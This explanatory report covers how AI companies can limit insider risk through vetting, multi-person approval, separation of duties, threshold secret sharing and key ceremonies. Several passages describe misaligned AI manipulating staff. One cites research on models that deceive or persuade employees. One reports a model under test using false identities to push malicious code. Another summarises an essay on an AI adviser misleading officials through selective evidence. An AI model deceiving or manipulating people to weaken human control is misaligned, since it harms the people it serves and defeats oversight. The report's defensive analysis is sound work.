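# Limiting an organisation's exposure to a few key people

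## What it means for an organisation to depend on a few people

Most organisations have a few people who can do far more damage than their colleagues, such as a systems administrator who can copy every file or a treasurer who can empty an account. An organisation is exposed to its key people when bribing, coercing, deceiving or persuading a few of them is enough to cause a disaster. Security engineers, banks and the operators of nuclear weapons have spent decades developing rules that reduce this exposure by requiring several people for a dangerous action, dividing access and knowledge, keeping backup staff, and monitoring what staff do.

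Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same problem. Much of what such a company owns is in its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to attack model weights. Some ways of stealing weights work through people rather than machines. *Picking AI's Brain*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists extortion and bribes among the methods.

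### Four ways to compromise a person

In this report, an insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or decisions, including contractors. Some specialists use the word more narrowly. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), an essay on personnel security and AI, reserves it for people who betray trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. By that definition, insiders are a small minority of any workforce. The British government's authority on personnel security long used a similar definition, but in 2023 it adopted one that covers everyone who has, or once had, authorised access or knowledge. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives an almost identical definition. The broad definition suits a study of exposure because nobody knows in advance which people with access will betray trust.

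A person is compromised when their judgement or access comes to serve someone else's ends, whether or not they know it. An employee who steals for himself is not compromised in this sense, though many of the same rules will restrain him. Martin and Mercer think the insiders who could do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outsider, such as a criminal group or a hostile intelligence agency. The outsider may recruit more than one person. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* includes a category, "collusive threats", for cases in which one or more insiders work with an outside party.

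A manipulator can compromise someone in four ways: bribery, coercion, deception and persuasion. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) sets out a taxonomy along these lines for an AI system that manipulates the staff around it, but the categories fit a human manipulator equally well. Bribery and coercion work on incentives, using a reward or a threat to make the act rational for someone whose beliefs and values stay the same. Deception creates a false belief, by an untrue statement or by leaving out the evidence against it. Persuasion changes what the person believes or values, through argument or through an appeal to bias and emotion, and the person then acts of their own accord.

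Suppose an outsider wants an engineer to send a copy of a model's weights to a certain server. If he bribes or threatens her, she hides what she does, although if threatened she might welcome a safe way to report it. If he deceives her, she thinks the server belongs to the company's new backup supplier and sees nothing to hide. If he persuades her, she knows what she is sending and to whom, and thinks it is right, perhaps because she has concluded that her employer will misuse the model and that others would handle it better. She neither feels nor shows guilt, because she believes she is keeping her promise to serve the public. Dassanayake and colleagues describe a case of this kind, in which employees become convinced that an AI system deserves moral consideration and campaign for its freedom "entirely in good-faith".

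A defence against one way of compromising an employee can therefore miss another. A check for unexplained money may find an engineer who has been bribed. An interview designed to detect a bad conscience may find both the bribed engineer and one who has been threatened. Neither will find an engineer who has been sincerely persuaded, and a loyalty oath will not stop her. Official guidance has begun to pay more attention to manipulation. CISA had revised its guide for insider-threat programmes by September 2026, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the new material covers AI used to manipulate or deceive.

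### Absence, disloyalty and four kinds of harm

Businesses usually use "key-person risk" to mean the risk of losing someone important, as when the founder dies or the only engineer who understands the billing system falls ill or resigns. Colleagues notice that kind of loss on the first morning. But a compromised person keeps working, with all their access, and probably does good work on most days, so the organisation may learn nothing until the harm is done.

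The remedies can also conflict. The remedy for absence is redundancy, which means having more people or safeguards than the minimum so that losing one does not stop the work or remove the protection. If two more engineers learn to run the storage system and receive full access to it, the company will survive a resignation, but an outsider who wants the files will have three people to target instead of one.

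Whether a given rule helps depends on the harm in question, and there are four to keep apart.

The simplest risk is that one person can leak a secret, and nobody can take it back afterwards. Model weights are digital files that a company can lock away, but know-how is harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. This knowledge sits partly in people's heads, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can sometimes give it away. Requiring two signatures doesn't stop someone from revealing it in conversation. Compartmentalisation does more to protect it, by dividing the organisation's information and systems so that access to one part gives no access to the others.

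An organisation can guard against a wrongful action, such as an improper payment or the release of a dangerous model, by using a system that requires a second person's approval. This doesn't help when someone withholds a needed action, because there is no action to approve. A duty officer bribed by an outsider to ignore an alarm leaves little trace, since a deliberate omission looks much like an oversight. Approval rules can make the problem worse, because each extra signature a safety measure requires adds a person who can hold it up.

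In the last case, nobody is left who can act. This is the ordinary key-person problem, but compromise can also cause it. If a company suspends its only two administrators on suspicion, it protects its files but can no longer run its own systems.

### The smallest sufficient group

It helps to compare arrangements by the size of the smallest sufficient group, which is the fewest people who can cause a given harm by acting together. If the size is one, bribing one person may be enough to cause the harm. The size is measured separately for each harm, so the same company can have a smallest sufficient group of one for theft and five for fraud.

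Cryptographers have precise terms for the same idea. In a secret-sharing scheme, a dealer splits a secret, such as the key to an encrypted file, into pieces and gives one to each user. Permitted sets of users can rebuild the secret by pooling their pieces, while any other set learns nothing about it. Beimel, Tassa and Weinreb, in *Characterizing Ideal Weighted Threshold Secret Sharing*, credit Blakley and Shamir with independently inventing secret sharing. They credit Ito, Saito and Nishizeki with extending it to any collection of permitted sets, provided that adding a user to a permitted set leaves it permitted.

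A set that can rebuild the secret is "authorised". An authorised set is minimal if it fails as soon as any member drops out. A user who needs nobody else is "self-sufficient". The translation to organisations is direct: let Γ stand for all the groups of people able to cause a certain harm, and the smallest sufficient group has size

min |B|, taken over every group B in Γ.

Minimal groups can differ in size. Beimel and colleagues give an example with four users who carry weights of 1, 1, 1 and 2, where a group needs a total weight of 3. If the first three users are managers and the fourth is a director, the three managers together reach 3, and so does the director with any one manager. The smallest sufficient group is therefore two people, and every such pair includes the director, so an outsider would start with the director.

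The analogy has limits. In cryptography the designer chooses the authorised sets and mathematics enforces the choice, but in an organisation Γ has to include everyone who is able to cause the harm, even unintended people such as a cleaner who holds a key to the server room. Adding members never weakens a group of users in a secret-sharing scheme, but it can weaken a conspiracy, since five people are more likely than two to include someone who loses their nerve and talks. The count also doesn't reflect how hard each person is to win over, or whether one effort can win over several. A common cause is one event or influence that compromises several people at once, so that their failures are not independent. For example, a single forged message from the chief executive can fool both approvers.

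### A worked example

A hypothetical company has forty staff and one AI model in public use. The company shapes the model's behaviour with instructions, a standing text placed before whatever a user types. An automatic alarm goes off when someone copies an unusual amount of data.

| Harm | Who can cause it | Smallest sufficient group | Number of such groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the model weights | Any one of the six engineers who run the storage system | 1 | 6 |
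| Change the deployed model's instructions | Any two of the ten product engineers: one writes the change, another approves it | 2 | 45 |
| Approve a dangerous release | The chief executive, the head of research and the head of safety, all three together | 3 | 1 |
| Silence the copying alarm | Whichever of the four duty officers is on shift | 1 | 4 |

The company's strictest rule requires three signatures to release a model. But one storage engineer can give the weights to a thief, who can then run the model without anyone's approval. If the disaster to avoid is a dangerous model in the wrong hands, the company's exposure is the smallest number of people who could cause it by any route, which is one.

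The alarm helps up to a point. To copy the weights undetected, an outsider needs two people, a storage engineer and the duty officer on shift. But small companies share out chores. If one of the six storage engineers also takes turns as duty officer, she can wait for her own shift, and the number of people needed drops back to one. The overlap is visible only when someone compares the names in the two rows of the table.

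As the last column shows, an outsider who wants to change the instructions can choose among 45 pairs and avoid anyone who looks incorruptible. Only one group can approve a release, so a single honest member can defeat the outsider's plan. But a single member who is dishonest or unreachable can also block a release that fixes a dangerous fault.

An obvious fix is to make the storage system refuse to copy the weights unless two of the six engineers agree. The smallest group that could steal the weights then grows from one person to two. A rule that an action needs the consent of two or more people is called multi-person approval. If any k of n named people are enough, here two of six, the rule is called a threshold. Ideally the system itself enforces the rule, because if it exists only on paper, one engineer can still copy the weights alone.

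### Limiting damage and choosing trustworthy people

The reasoning behind that repair predates the AI industry. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for secure computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and two of them apply equally well to staff and software.

One is separation of privilege, the principle that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. The owner can give the keys to different people, programs or organisations, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. This covers an employee who is deceived as well as one who betrays the organisation. Saltzer and Schroeder credited R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the principle was relevant to computers, and took their illustrations from bank deposit boxes and from nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both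 give the correct command. Smith (2012), in a retrospective on the principles, adds the example of the safe that held the launch codes for Titan II missiles. It had two padlocks, and neither member of the launch team could fire the missile alone.

The other principle is least privilege, which for staff means giving each person only the access their work needs. Saltzer and Schroeder justified it mainly as a way to limit the damage a person or program can do through accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer suspects when somebody misuses a privilege.

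Least privilege and separation of privilege change different columns of the table. If only two of the six storage engineers need to read the weights, least privilege cuts the number of people who could steal them alone from six to two, but the smallest sufficient group is still one person. Separation of privilege raises that minimum to two.

Smith judges that both principles have lasted, although separation of privilege now goes by several names, including "segregation of duties". These names can obscure the difference between separation of duties and multi-person approval. Separation of duties here means splitting a task so that no one person performs all its steps, as when one clerk adds suppliers to the payment list and another pays the invoices. Multi-person approval puts two people on the same step. Saltzer and Schroeder had more doubts about keeping a record of attacks, because an intruder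 able to alter data might alter the record too. Logging is now routine despite those doubts. Monitoring, which means recording and examining what staff do in order to detect or deter abuse, relies on such records.

All of this limits the damage a person can do, which is a separate task from choosing people who won't do any. Personnel security, as Martin and Mercer describe it, aims to ensure that the people with access are trustworthy and remain so. Good vetting lowers the chance that any given engineer will sell the weights, but it doesn't change the figures in the table, because the table records only what people are able to do.

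Organisations have good reasons not to rely on selection alone. Martin and Mercer favour selection but concede that only limited evidence supports many of its practices and that practitioners still struggle to find valid warning signs. Most known insiders turned after they joined, so even a thorough check at hiring would have come too early.

Martin and Mercer point out that access restrictions are never completely secure, that a determined insider can often get round them, and that people accumulate access as they change jobs because nobody cancels their old permissions. Rules that require several people to act together also depend on how trustworthy the staff are. If four of the six storage engineers were open to bribery, an outsider could satisfy the two-of-six rule by bribing any of six pairs.

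## How people are bribed, deceived or persuaded, and how often

To judge whether a two-of-six rule is strong enough, a designer needs a rough estimate of p, the probability that someone compromises each of the six engineers within a given period. This probability depends on the attacker. An intelligence officer who spends two years befriending an administrator is a greater threat than a stranger who sends one email to the whole company. It also depends on the person's role, which affects who will take the trouble to approach them and what they could hand over.

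Exposure also adds up over time. If each attempt on a person succeeds with probability q, and one attempt has no effect on the next, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If someone faces one attempt a month and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 11% over a year and 45% over five years. This assumes that attempts don't affect each other, but someone who has seen through one trick may be warier of the next. Even so, a small monthly risk can become a large one when the same person holds a job for a decade.

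The difficulty lies in finding q. Some of the most detailed records concern people who betrayed their governments.

### American spies since 1947

In 1986 the US Defense Department founded PERSEREC, a research centre on personnel security, after the navy radioman John Walker was found to have spied for 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) uses the centre's database to describe 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences between 1947 and 2015. Most of the evidence comes from public sources. Some of the 209 defected, died or received immunity before a court could convict them.

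Herbig's coders assigned each person a main motive. "Divided loyalties" means putting another country or a cause ahead of the United States, and "ingratiation" means wanting to please someone.

| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
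| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

Money is the most common motive, but among people who began committing espionage after 1990, divided loyalties motivated only one fewer person. Herbig attributes the rise in divided loyalties partly to closer ties between countries and partly to a wider definition of espionage, which now includes leaks to the press and breaches of export law. Coercion is rare, and it was not a main motive for anyone who began after 1979. That may reflect who ends up in the database as much as how well threats work, because an employee who reports a threat never becomes a case.

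A money motive does not always mean that somebody offered a bribe. Of the 207 people whose route into spying is known, 120 volunteered, often by visiting or telephoning an embassy. The other 87 were recruited, 57 by foreign intelligence services and 30 by friends or relatives. Their cases come closest to compromise as defined earlier, since someone else set out to use them.

Of the spies who began after 1990 and whose payments are known, 68% received no money. Across all three periods, the authorities intercepted about half of the unpaid spies before they could pass anything on, and about another quarter acted out of ideology or divided loyalties and did not seek payment. Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades out of commitment to its revolution and took no pay, so a check of their bank accounts would have found nothing.

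Recruiters can bribe and deceive the same person. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman who worked for a Chinese government contact, met the Pentagon weapons analyst Gregg Bergersen at a party in 2006. He took Bergersen to restaurants, paid for trips to Las Vegas and covered his gambling there. He also suggested that Bergersen might become a partner in a consulting firm. He asked first for reports that anyone could read, then for restricted ones, then for secrets. Bergersen took the cash knowing that he could go to prison for it, but he thought the documents were going to Taiwan when they were going to China. Another of Kuo's friends, James Fondren, wrote 30 paid papers for the same contact between 1997 and 2008, and for much of that period he held a senior post and a Top Secret clearance. Both men first knew Kuo as a generous friend. According to work on recruitment that Herbig cites, a small favour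 creates a sense of obligation, and the exchange of favours can then escalate.

Of the 155 people who succeeded in passing information, 38 spied for less than a year, 61 for between one and five years, and 56 for five years or more. These figures cover only the time spent spying, so anyone discovered some time after stopping went undetected for longer. The share of long careers fell from 37% of those who began before 1980 to 18% of those who began after 1990, which Herbig finds heartening. Some of the fall may not be real, because the most recent long-serving spies are the most likely to be still spying undetected. Since spies can stay active for years, an outsider who needs two people at once can recruit them years apart.

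The people on record also include junior staff. About 44% of those who began spying after 1990 held no current security clearance. Randy Jeffries, a messenger at a Washington transcription company in 1985, would have looked harmless on an organisation chart. He had been in his low-paid job for two months when he took home classified testimony that he was supposed to destroy, then offered it to the Soviet military office.

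Turning these cases into a probability is harder. The database averages about three offenders a year. If three million people had access to secrets at any one time, a number chosen only for illustration, that would be one known offender per million people per year. This would be a poor estimate of p because it counts only spies who came to light and averages over a vast number of people whom no foreign service ever approached. An engineer who can copy a valuable model is not an average member of that population. The share of approaches that succeed would be more useful, but no one can calculate it from a list of successes and failed volunteers, because the list leaves out people who quietly refused.

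### Deception by email

Tests that use fake phishing emails record the people who refuse as well as those who comply. A phishing email is made to look like a message from someone the reader trusts and asks them to click on a link, which may install harmful software or collect a password. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of such tests in 2023 on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Each employee received one of ten fake emails about once a month, and anyone who clicked on the link failed.

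The hospital randomly assigned every employee to one of five groups. Employees in four of the groups saw a training page after a click, ranging from general tips to an interactive lesson about the email they had just fallen for. The fifth, a control group, saw an ordinary error message and got no training. Comparing the others with this group made it possible to tell whether a falling failure rate came from better training or from less convincing emails.

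In a typical phishing test about 10% of employees failed, but over the eight months more than 56% clicked at least once. People who resisted one email often fell for another, since the total would have stayed near 10% if the same employees had failed every time. Ho and colleagues found that passing one test only weakly predicted passing the next.

The formula above gives similar results. With a 10% chance of clicking on each monthly email, the share of staff deceived at least once would be 10% after one month, 34% after four, 57% after eight and 72% after twelve. The match with the measured figure is partly luck, because click rates varied enormously between emails. HR Dive, a trade publication for personnel managers, reports that 1.8% of employees clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a false notice about changes to the holiday policy. The value of p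 therefore depends on whether an email is about something staff care about. Eight emails like the first would deceive about 14% of staff at least once, and eight like the second about 95%.

Training did little to stop employees clicking on phishing emails. How recently an employee had taken the annual security course was not clearly related to whether they clicked. The training pages that followed a click lowered the average failure rate by only 2%. More than half of the visits to those pages ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of users formally completed the material. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

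Given enough attempts, most of the hospital staff in the trial fell for at least one deceptive email, so even a competent workforce with regular training can contain many people whom a stranger can deceive. But a busy employee can click on an email in a second, which is a smaller mistake than approving the transfer of a model's weights, and hospital staff are less likely to expect spies than staff at a company that warns them about espionage.

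### How AI compares with expert persuaders

Persuading someone takes longer than getting them to click a link, and until recently it required a skilled person's time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems could persuade people better than human experts could. Their four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

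In the first experiment, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. In the second experiment, some of the debaters returned after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

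| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Four were world champions. The AI systems still moved opinion by about 13 points, more than the estimated effect of any individual human. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of humans. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

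The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the quantity of information they provide. The debaters took a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote about 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An AI system posing as a colleague in a chat window would have to write at a colleague's speed and length, so it would lose much of its advantage in any single conversation, but it could still hold thousands of such conversations at little cost.

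An engineer guarding model weights may be harder to persuade than these participants, who were strangers to the persuader and discussed public policy with nothing at stake for themselves. They had no duty to be suspicious, no colleague to consult and no employer to answer to. Changing an opinion by 13 points is also a much smaller step than getting someone to break a rule, although the donations show that persuasion can lead people to act. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who already knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, which suggests that expertise helps a little. But each conversation lasted only a quarter of an hour, and an employee could be easier to persuade if they work with the same AI system every day for months.

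### A sincere convert

The best-known employee of an AI company to change his mind in this way did so without being bribed. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, came to believe that LaMDA, a conversational language model he was testing, was sentient. He told his superiors, who rejected the claim, and then spoke to the press and published an edited transcript of his conversations with the model. Google placed him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him that July.

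Nobody had paid or threatened Lemoine, and he thought he was doing right by a being that could not defend itself. He closely resembles Dassanayake and colleagues' good-faith campaigner, described earlier. But there is no good evidence that LaMDA planned to win him over, so the case shows how conviction can form but is not an example of a successful attack. Lemoine also argued openly and did not steal the model. A convert who had concluded that openness would fail might have kept quiet, giving his employer far less warning. One case in a workforce of Google's size is too little to estimate a rate from, but it shows that p is above zero even when no human attacker is involved.

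### Whether AI can persuade professionals who are on their guard

No one has yet shown AI persuading alert professionals to commit serious breaches of security. The phishing trial tested people who were busy with something else, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested people who had no reason to resist. Dassanayake and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, conceded in July 2025 that models had not carried out sophisticated manipulation in real settings. There has been at least one real attempt since then. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) cites an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, in which a model under test used false identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. He refused, which could count as evidence that vigilant people can resist such pressure.

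*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about future AI systems that advise politicians and officials, describes an adviser that has been right so often that trusting it is in the listener's own interest. Its one false claim looks like all the true ones. The essay argues that sceptics are wrong to picture a salesman whose pitch a professional would spot. The adviser may not even need to lie, because it can show the evidence on one side and leave out the rest. Being on guard doesn't help much if nothing looks unusual, and a person who checks everything works more slowly than rivals who don't. If colleagues rely on the same system, their agreement will seem to confirm what it told them.

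The essay offers an argument but no new data, and it assumes AI systems far more capable than today's that are actively trying to mislead. Still, the mechanism it describes is familiar. Kuo spent time and money befriending Bergersen, then asked him for a little more each time. The sceptic's case is strongest when a stranger makes a single approach to someone who expects trouble. It is much weaker for a relationship that has lasted a year, which no experiment described here has tested.

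Experts disagree about the size of the effect. Levy and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, surveyed eight researchers who had worked on the loss of human control over AI or on related subjects such as cybersecurity. Only some of them had studied AI persuasion. They were given five situations inside an AI company and asked how much more likely a decision that weakened human control would become if an AI system were secretly pursuing its own aims. The questions covered the present and the next two years.

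On average, the experts put the increase at roughly 20 to 30 percentage points, but their answers varied widely. For one of the five situations, the answers ran from under 5 points to more than 30, and each option on the scale was chosen by at least one expert. Those who gave lower estimates tended to expect that automated monitors would catch the problem or that the AI system would struggle to keep up a deception for weeks. Those who gave higher estimates tended to assume that the system had overcome those obstacles, and then considered how far a person would trust a reliable assistant. The experts therefore disagreed partly because they were answering different questions, but they also differed over whether an emotional bond with an AI system would sway anyone.

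These are opinions from a very small group. The organisers had shown the participants Hackenburg and colleagues' results as background, so the survey is not independent support for those results. The estimates also apply only if an AI system is trying to mislead, and they don't measure how likely that is.

### Choosing a figure to design with

None of this evidence gives a value of p for an engineer at an AI company, but a designer can try several values and check whether an arrangement still works at each. The three used here are judgements informed by the evidence. For an employee whom no capable attacker has singled out, 1% over several years is cautious, given how few known spies there are. For an engineer who controls something valuable and faces a patient, well-funded intelligence service over the same period, 10% is a reasonable starting point, though the true value could be higher.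 For a small mistake under repeated attempts, such as clicking on a bad link, the hospital trial supports 50% or more within a year.

In the hypothetical company described earlier, any one of six storage engineers can copy the model weights. If each has the same probability p of helping an outsider, willingly or unwittingly, and nothing influences all six together, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − p)^6. That chance is 6% when p is 1%, 47% when p is 10%, and 98% when p is 50%.

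## Requiring several people to approve a dangerous action

Requiring two of the six storage engineers to approve access would make the hypothetical company's model weights harder to steal, especially if each engineer is unlikely to help an outsider. If each has a 1% chance of helping, the chance that the outsider can get the weights falls from 6% to 0.15%. At 10% per engineer, it falls from 47% to 11%. At 50%, it falls only from 98% to 89%, because on average three of the six would help.

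### Splitting a task and sharing a step

One form of multi-person approval is dual control, in which two particular people must both act, such as by each turning a key. A threshold rule is more flexible because it requires only a set number of people from a larger group, so work can continue when one key holder is absent.

Separation of duties, which gives different steps to different people, works only if each person can check the previous step against independent evidence. In the earlier example of the two clerks, if the second pays any invoice from a listed supplier, the first can list a fake supplier, send an invoice in its name and collect the money. Although both clerks take part, the smallest sufficient group for the fraud is one person, because the second clerk helps without knowing it.

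David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney built a model of commercial security around dividing a transaction among several people. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), they argued that military systems concentrated on who may read a secret, while businesses worried more about fraud and error, and so about who may change a record and how. They gave the example of a purchase with four steps: authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorising payment. Payment goes ahead only if the first three steps were done properly. If a different person performs each step, the books should match the goods in the warehouse unless some of those people conspire.

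The model turns this practice into rules for a computer. Staff can change a protected record only by running an approved program, which an inspector has certified to leave the records in a valid state. The computer keeps a list of which programs each user may run and on which records, and it refuses everything else. The inspector must also confirm that the list assigns conflicting steps to different people. Each program adds an entry to a log that nobody can rewrite, and a separate procedure tests whether the records are consistent.

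A person who certifies programs or edits the list must not also run those programs on the protected records. Otherwise the clerk who adds suppliers could get round the other rules by giving himself permission to pay them.

The paper led to a workshop in October of the same year, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Nash and Poland objected that a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions enforced a sensible policy, including separation of duties, but did not satisfy Clark and Wilson's rules. An organisation can therefore separate duties well without following the model exactly. Nash and Poland were also interested in dynamic separation, in which people have no fixed roles but may not perform conflicting steps on the same item. The hypothetical company's ten product engineers work this way,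 since any of them can write or approve a change but nobody can approve their own.

### Barings Bank

The British bank Barings collapsed in February 1995 because of losses run up by one trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson. He managed both the trading desk and the settlement office, which recorded trades, confirmed them and arranged payment. In most banks, the settlement staff would have noticed his losses when they compared his claims with the exchange's records. But Leeson could tell the staff what to record, and he hid the losses in an account numbered 88888.

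According to the official inquiry by the Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision, Barings' hidden losses were £23 million at the end of 1993, £208 million at the end of 1994 and £827 million when the bank collapsed. Barings' own auditors visited Singapore in the summer of 1994, warned that Leeson held too much power and recommended that he stop running the settlement office, but he kept running it. About three-quarters of the final loss came in 1995, so separating his trading and settlement jobs in autumn 1994 could have saved the bank, even though the fraud was already two years old.

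Nobody had bribed or deceived Leeson into doing this, so he was not compromised in the sense used here, but an outsider who had won him over could have exploited the same weakness. The case also shows that assigning steps to different people is not enough. Clerks in the settlement office handled the entries, but they reported to Leeson, whose trades they were supposed to check.

### Five key holders

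Suppose five people each hold a key to a dangerous action, and each has a 2% chance of being compromised over some period. The 2% is an assumption chosen for the example, not a measurement. Suppose also that compromising one person makes no difference to the others. The chance that at least k of the five are compromised is

P(at least k) = Σ C(5, j) × 0.02^j × 0.98^(5−j), summed over j from k to 5,

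where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from five.

If five people each hold a key and each independently has a 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that nobody is compromised is 0.98^5, or 90.39%. If one key is enough to act, abuse is possible in the remaining 9.6% of cases. Exactly one person is compromised in 9.22% of cases, so if the action needs two keys, abuse is possible in only 0.38%. Requiring three keys also excludes the cases with exactly two compromised holders, which leaves about 0.0078%, or 1 in 12,900.

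Raising the threshold also makes it easier to block a legitimate action. Three people must refuse to block it under a three-of-five rule, but only one must refuse under a five-of-five rule.

| Keys needed | Chance that compromised holders can act | Refusals needed to block | Chance that compromised holders can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 5 | 1 in 310 million |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 4 | 1 in 1.3 million |
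| 3 of 5 | 0.0078% | 3 | 0.0078% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 1.3 million | 2 | 0.38% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 310 million | 1 | 9.6% |

Requiring all five keys would almost eliminate the risk of a wrongful action, but a single compromised holder could block every rightful one. With a threshold of three, it takes three compromised holders either to force a wrongful action or to block a rightful one. This suits actions for which wrongful use and wrongful refusal are about equally harmful. A company that fears one more than the other should change the threshold.

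These results depend heavily on the assumed 2% chance that any one holder is compromised. If that chance is 10%, the figures for requiring one, two and three keys become 41%, 8.1% and 0.86%. The individual risk is five times higher, but the risk under a three-key rule is about 110 times higher, because three compromises have to happen. For the same reason, the calculation fails if one event can compromise several holders at once.

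### Dividing a secret with arithmetic

A threshold rule, which requires a minimum number of people to approve an action, needs a mechanism to enforce it. Physical locks quickly become unmanageable, as *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows with an old textbook problem. If eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present, they need at least 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

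Shamir's method instead turns the secret into a number, a, and uses a curve whose height at x = 0 is a. Two points determine a straight line, and three points determine a curve of the form a + bx + cx², so any three points on such a curve reveal the secret. For a threshold of k, the method uses a curve that k points determine.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any three of five people should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17, a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of people. The dealer picks two random numbers, here 6 and 3, and forms the curve

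q(x) = 7 + 6x + 3x².

Each person receives the curve's value at a different point. At x = 1 the curve gives 7 + 6 + 3 = 16. At x = 2 it gives 7 + 12 + 12 = 31, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 17. The five shares are 16, 14, 1, 11 and 10. The dealer then destroys the curve.

If the first three people meet, they can find the value at x = 0 from a standard formula for curves of this type:

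secret = 3 × (share 1) − 3 × (share 2) + (share 3) = 48 − 42 + 1 = 7.

Any other three people can do the same with different multipliers. But if only the first two meet, they can work out only that the secret equals 6 plus the third share. That share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different secret, so they have learned nothing about the secret and a faster computer would not help. A real key is a vastly larger number, but the steps are the same.

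Shamir recommended issuing n = 2k − 1 shares, where k is the number needed to recover the key, as in three of five. The owner can then recover the key after losing k − 1 shares, while a thief who steals k − 1 shares learns nothing about it. Shamir also pointed out that a dealer can replace all the shares without changing the secret by drawing a new curve through the same starting point. Because old and new shares cannot be combined, this helps against an outsider who recruits key holders years apart, unless those recruited before the change also hand over their new shares.

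Shamir suggested giving a company's president three shares of the signing key so that he could sign cheques alone. Signing still requires three shares, but one person can now supply them all. In the same example, a machine collects three shares, briefly rebuilds the key and then erases it. Anyone who had tampered with the machine could keep the key, so a company has to protect the place where the shares are combined as well as the shares themselves.

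### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. One of its affiliates does the work of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which includes guarding a cryptographic key that much of the domain name system relies on.

The domain name system finds the numerical address for a name such as example.com. A security extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that software can check that nobody altered the answer on the way. The signatures form a chain, with the root key signing key at the top. This key signs the keys that the American company Verisign uses to sign the list of top-level domains, such as .com. Someone who misused the root key could make false answers look genuine to any software that checks the signatures.

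IANA uses the root key only at formal ceremonies. These usually take place four times a year, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, and at a typical one, IANA signs Verisign's keys for a three-month period. The key is inside a tamper-resistant device that never connects to a network. The device signs documents but does not release the key, except in encrypted form for backup.

IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people from four roles to reach the signing device and switch it on. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness, both trained staff, must enter the safe room together. One safe holds the device and another holds safe deposit boxes, and a different member of staff knows the combination to each safe. The boxes contain the smartcards that activate the device. These cards belong to seven crypto officers, three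 of whom must attend. Opening a box requires the officer's key and a second key held by the administrator.

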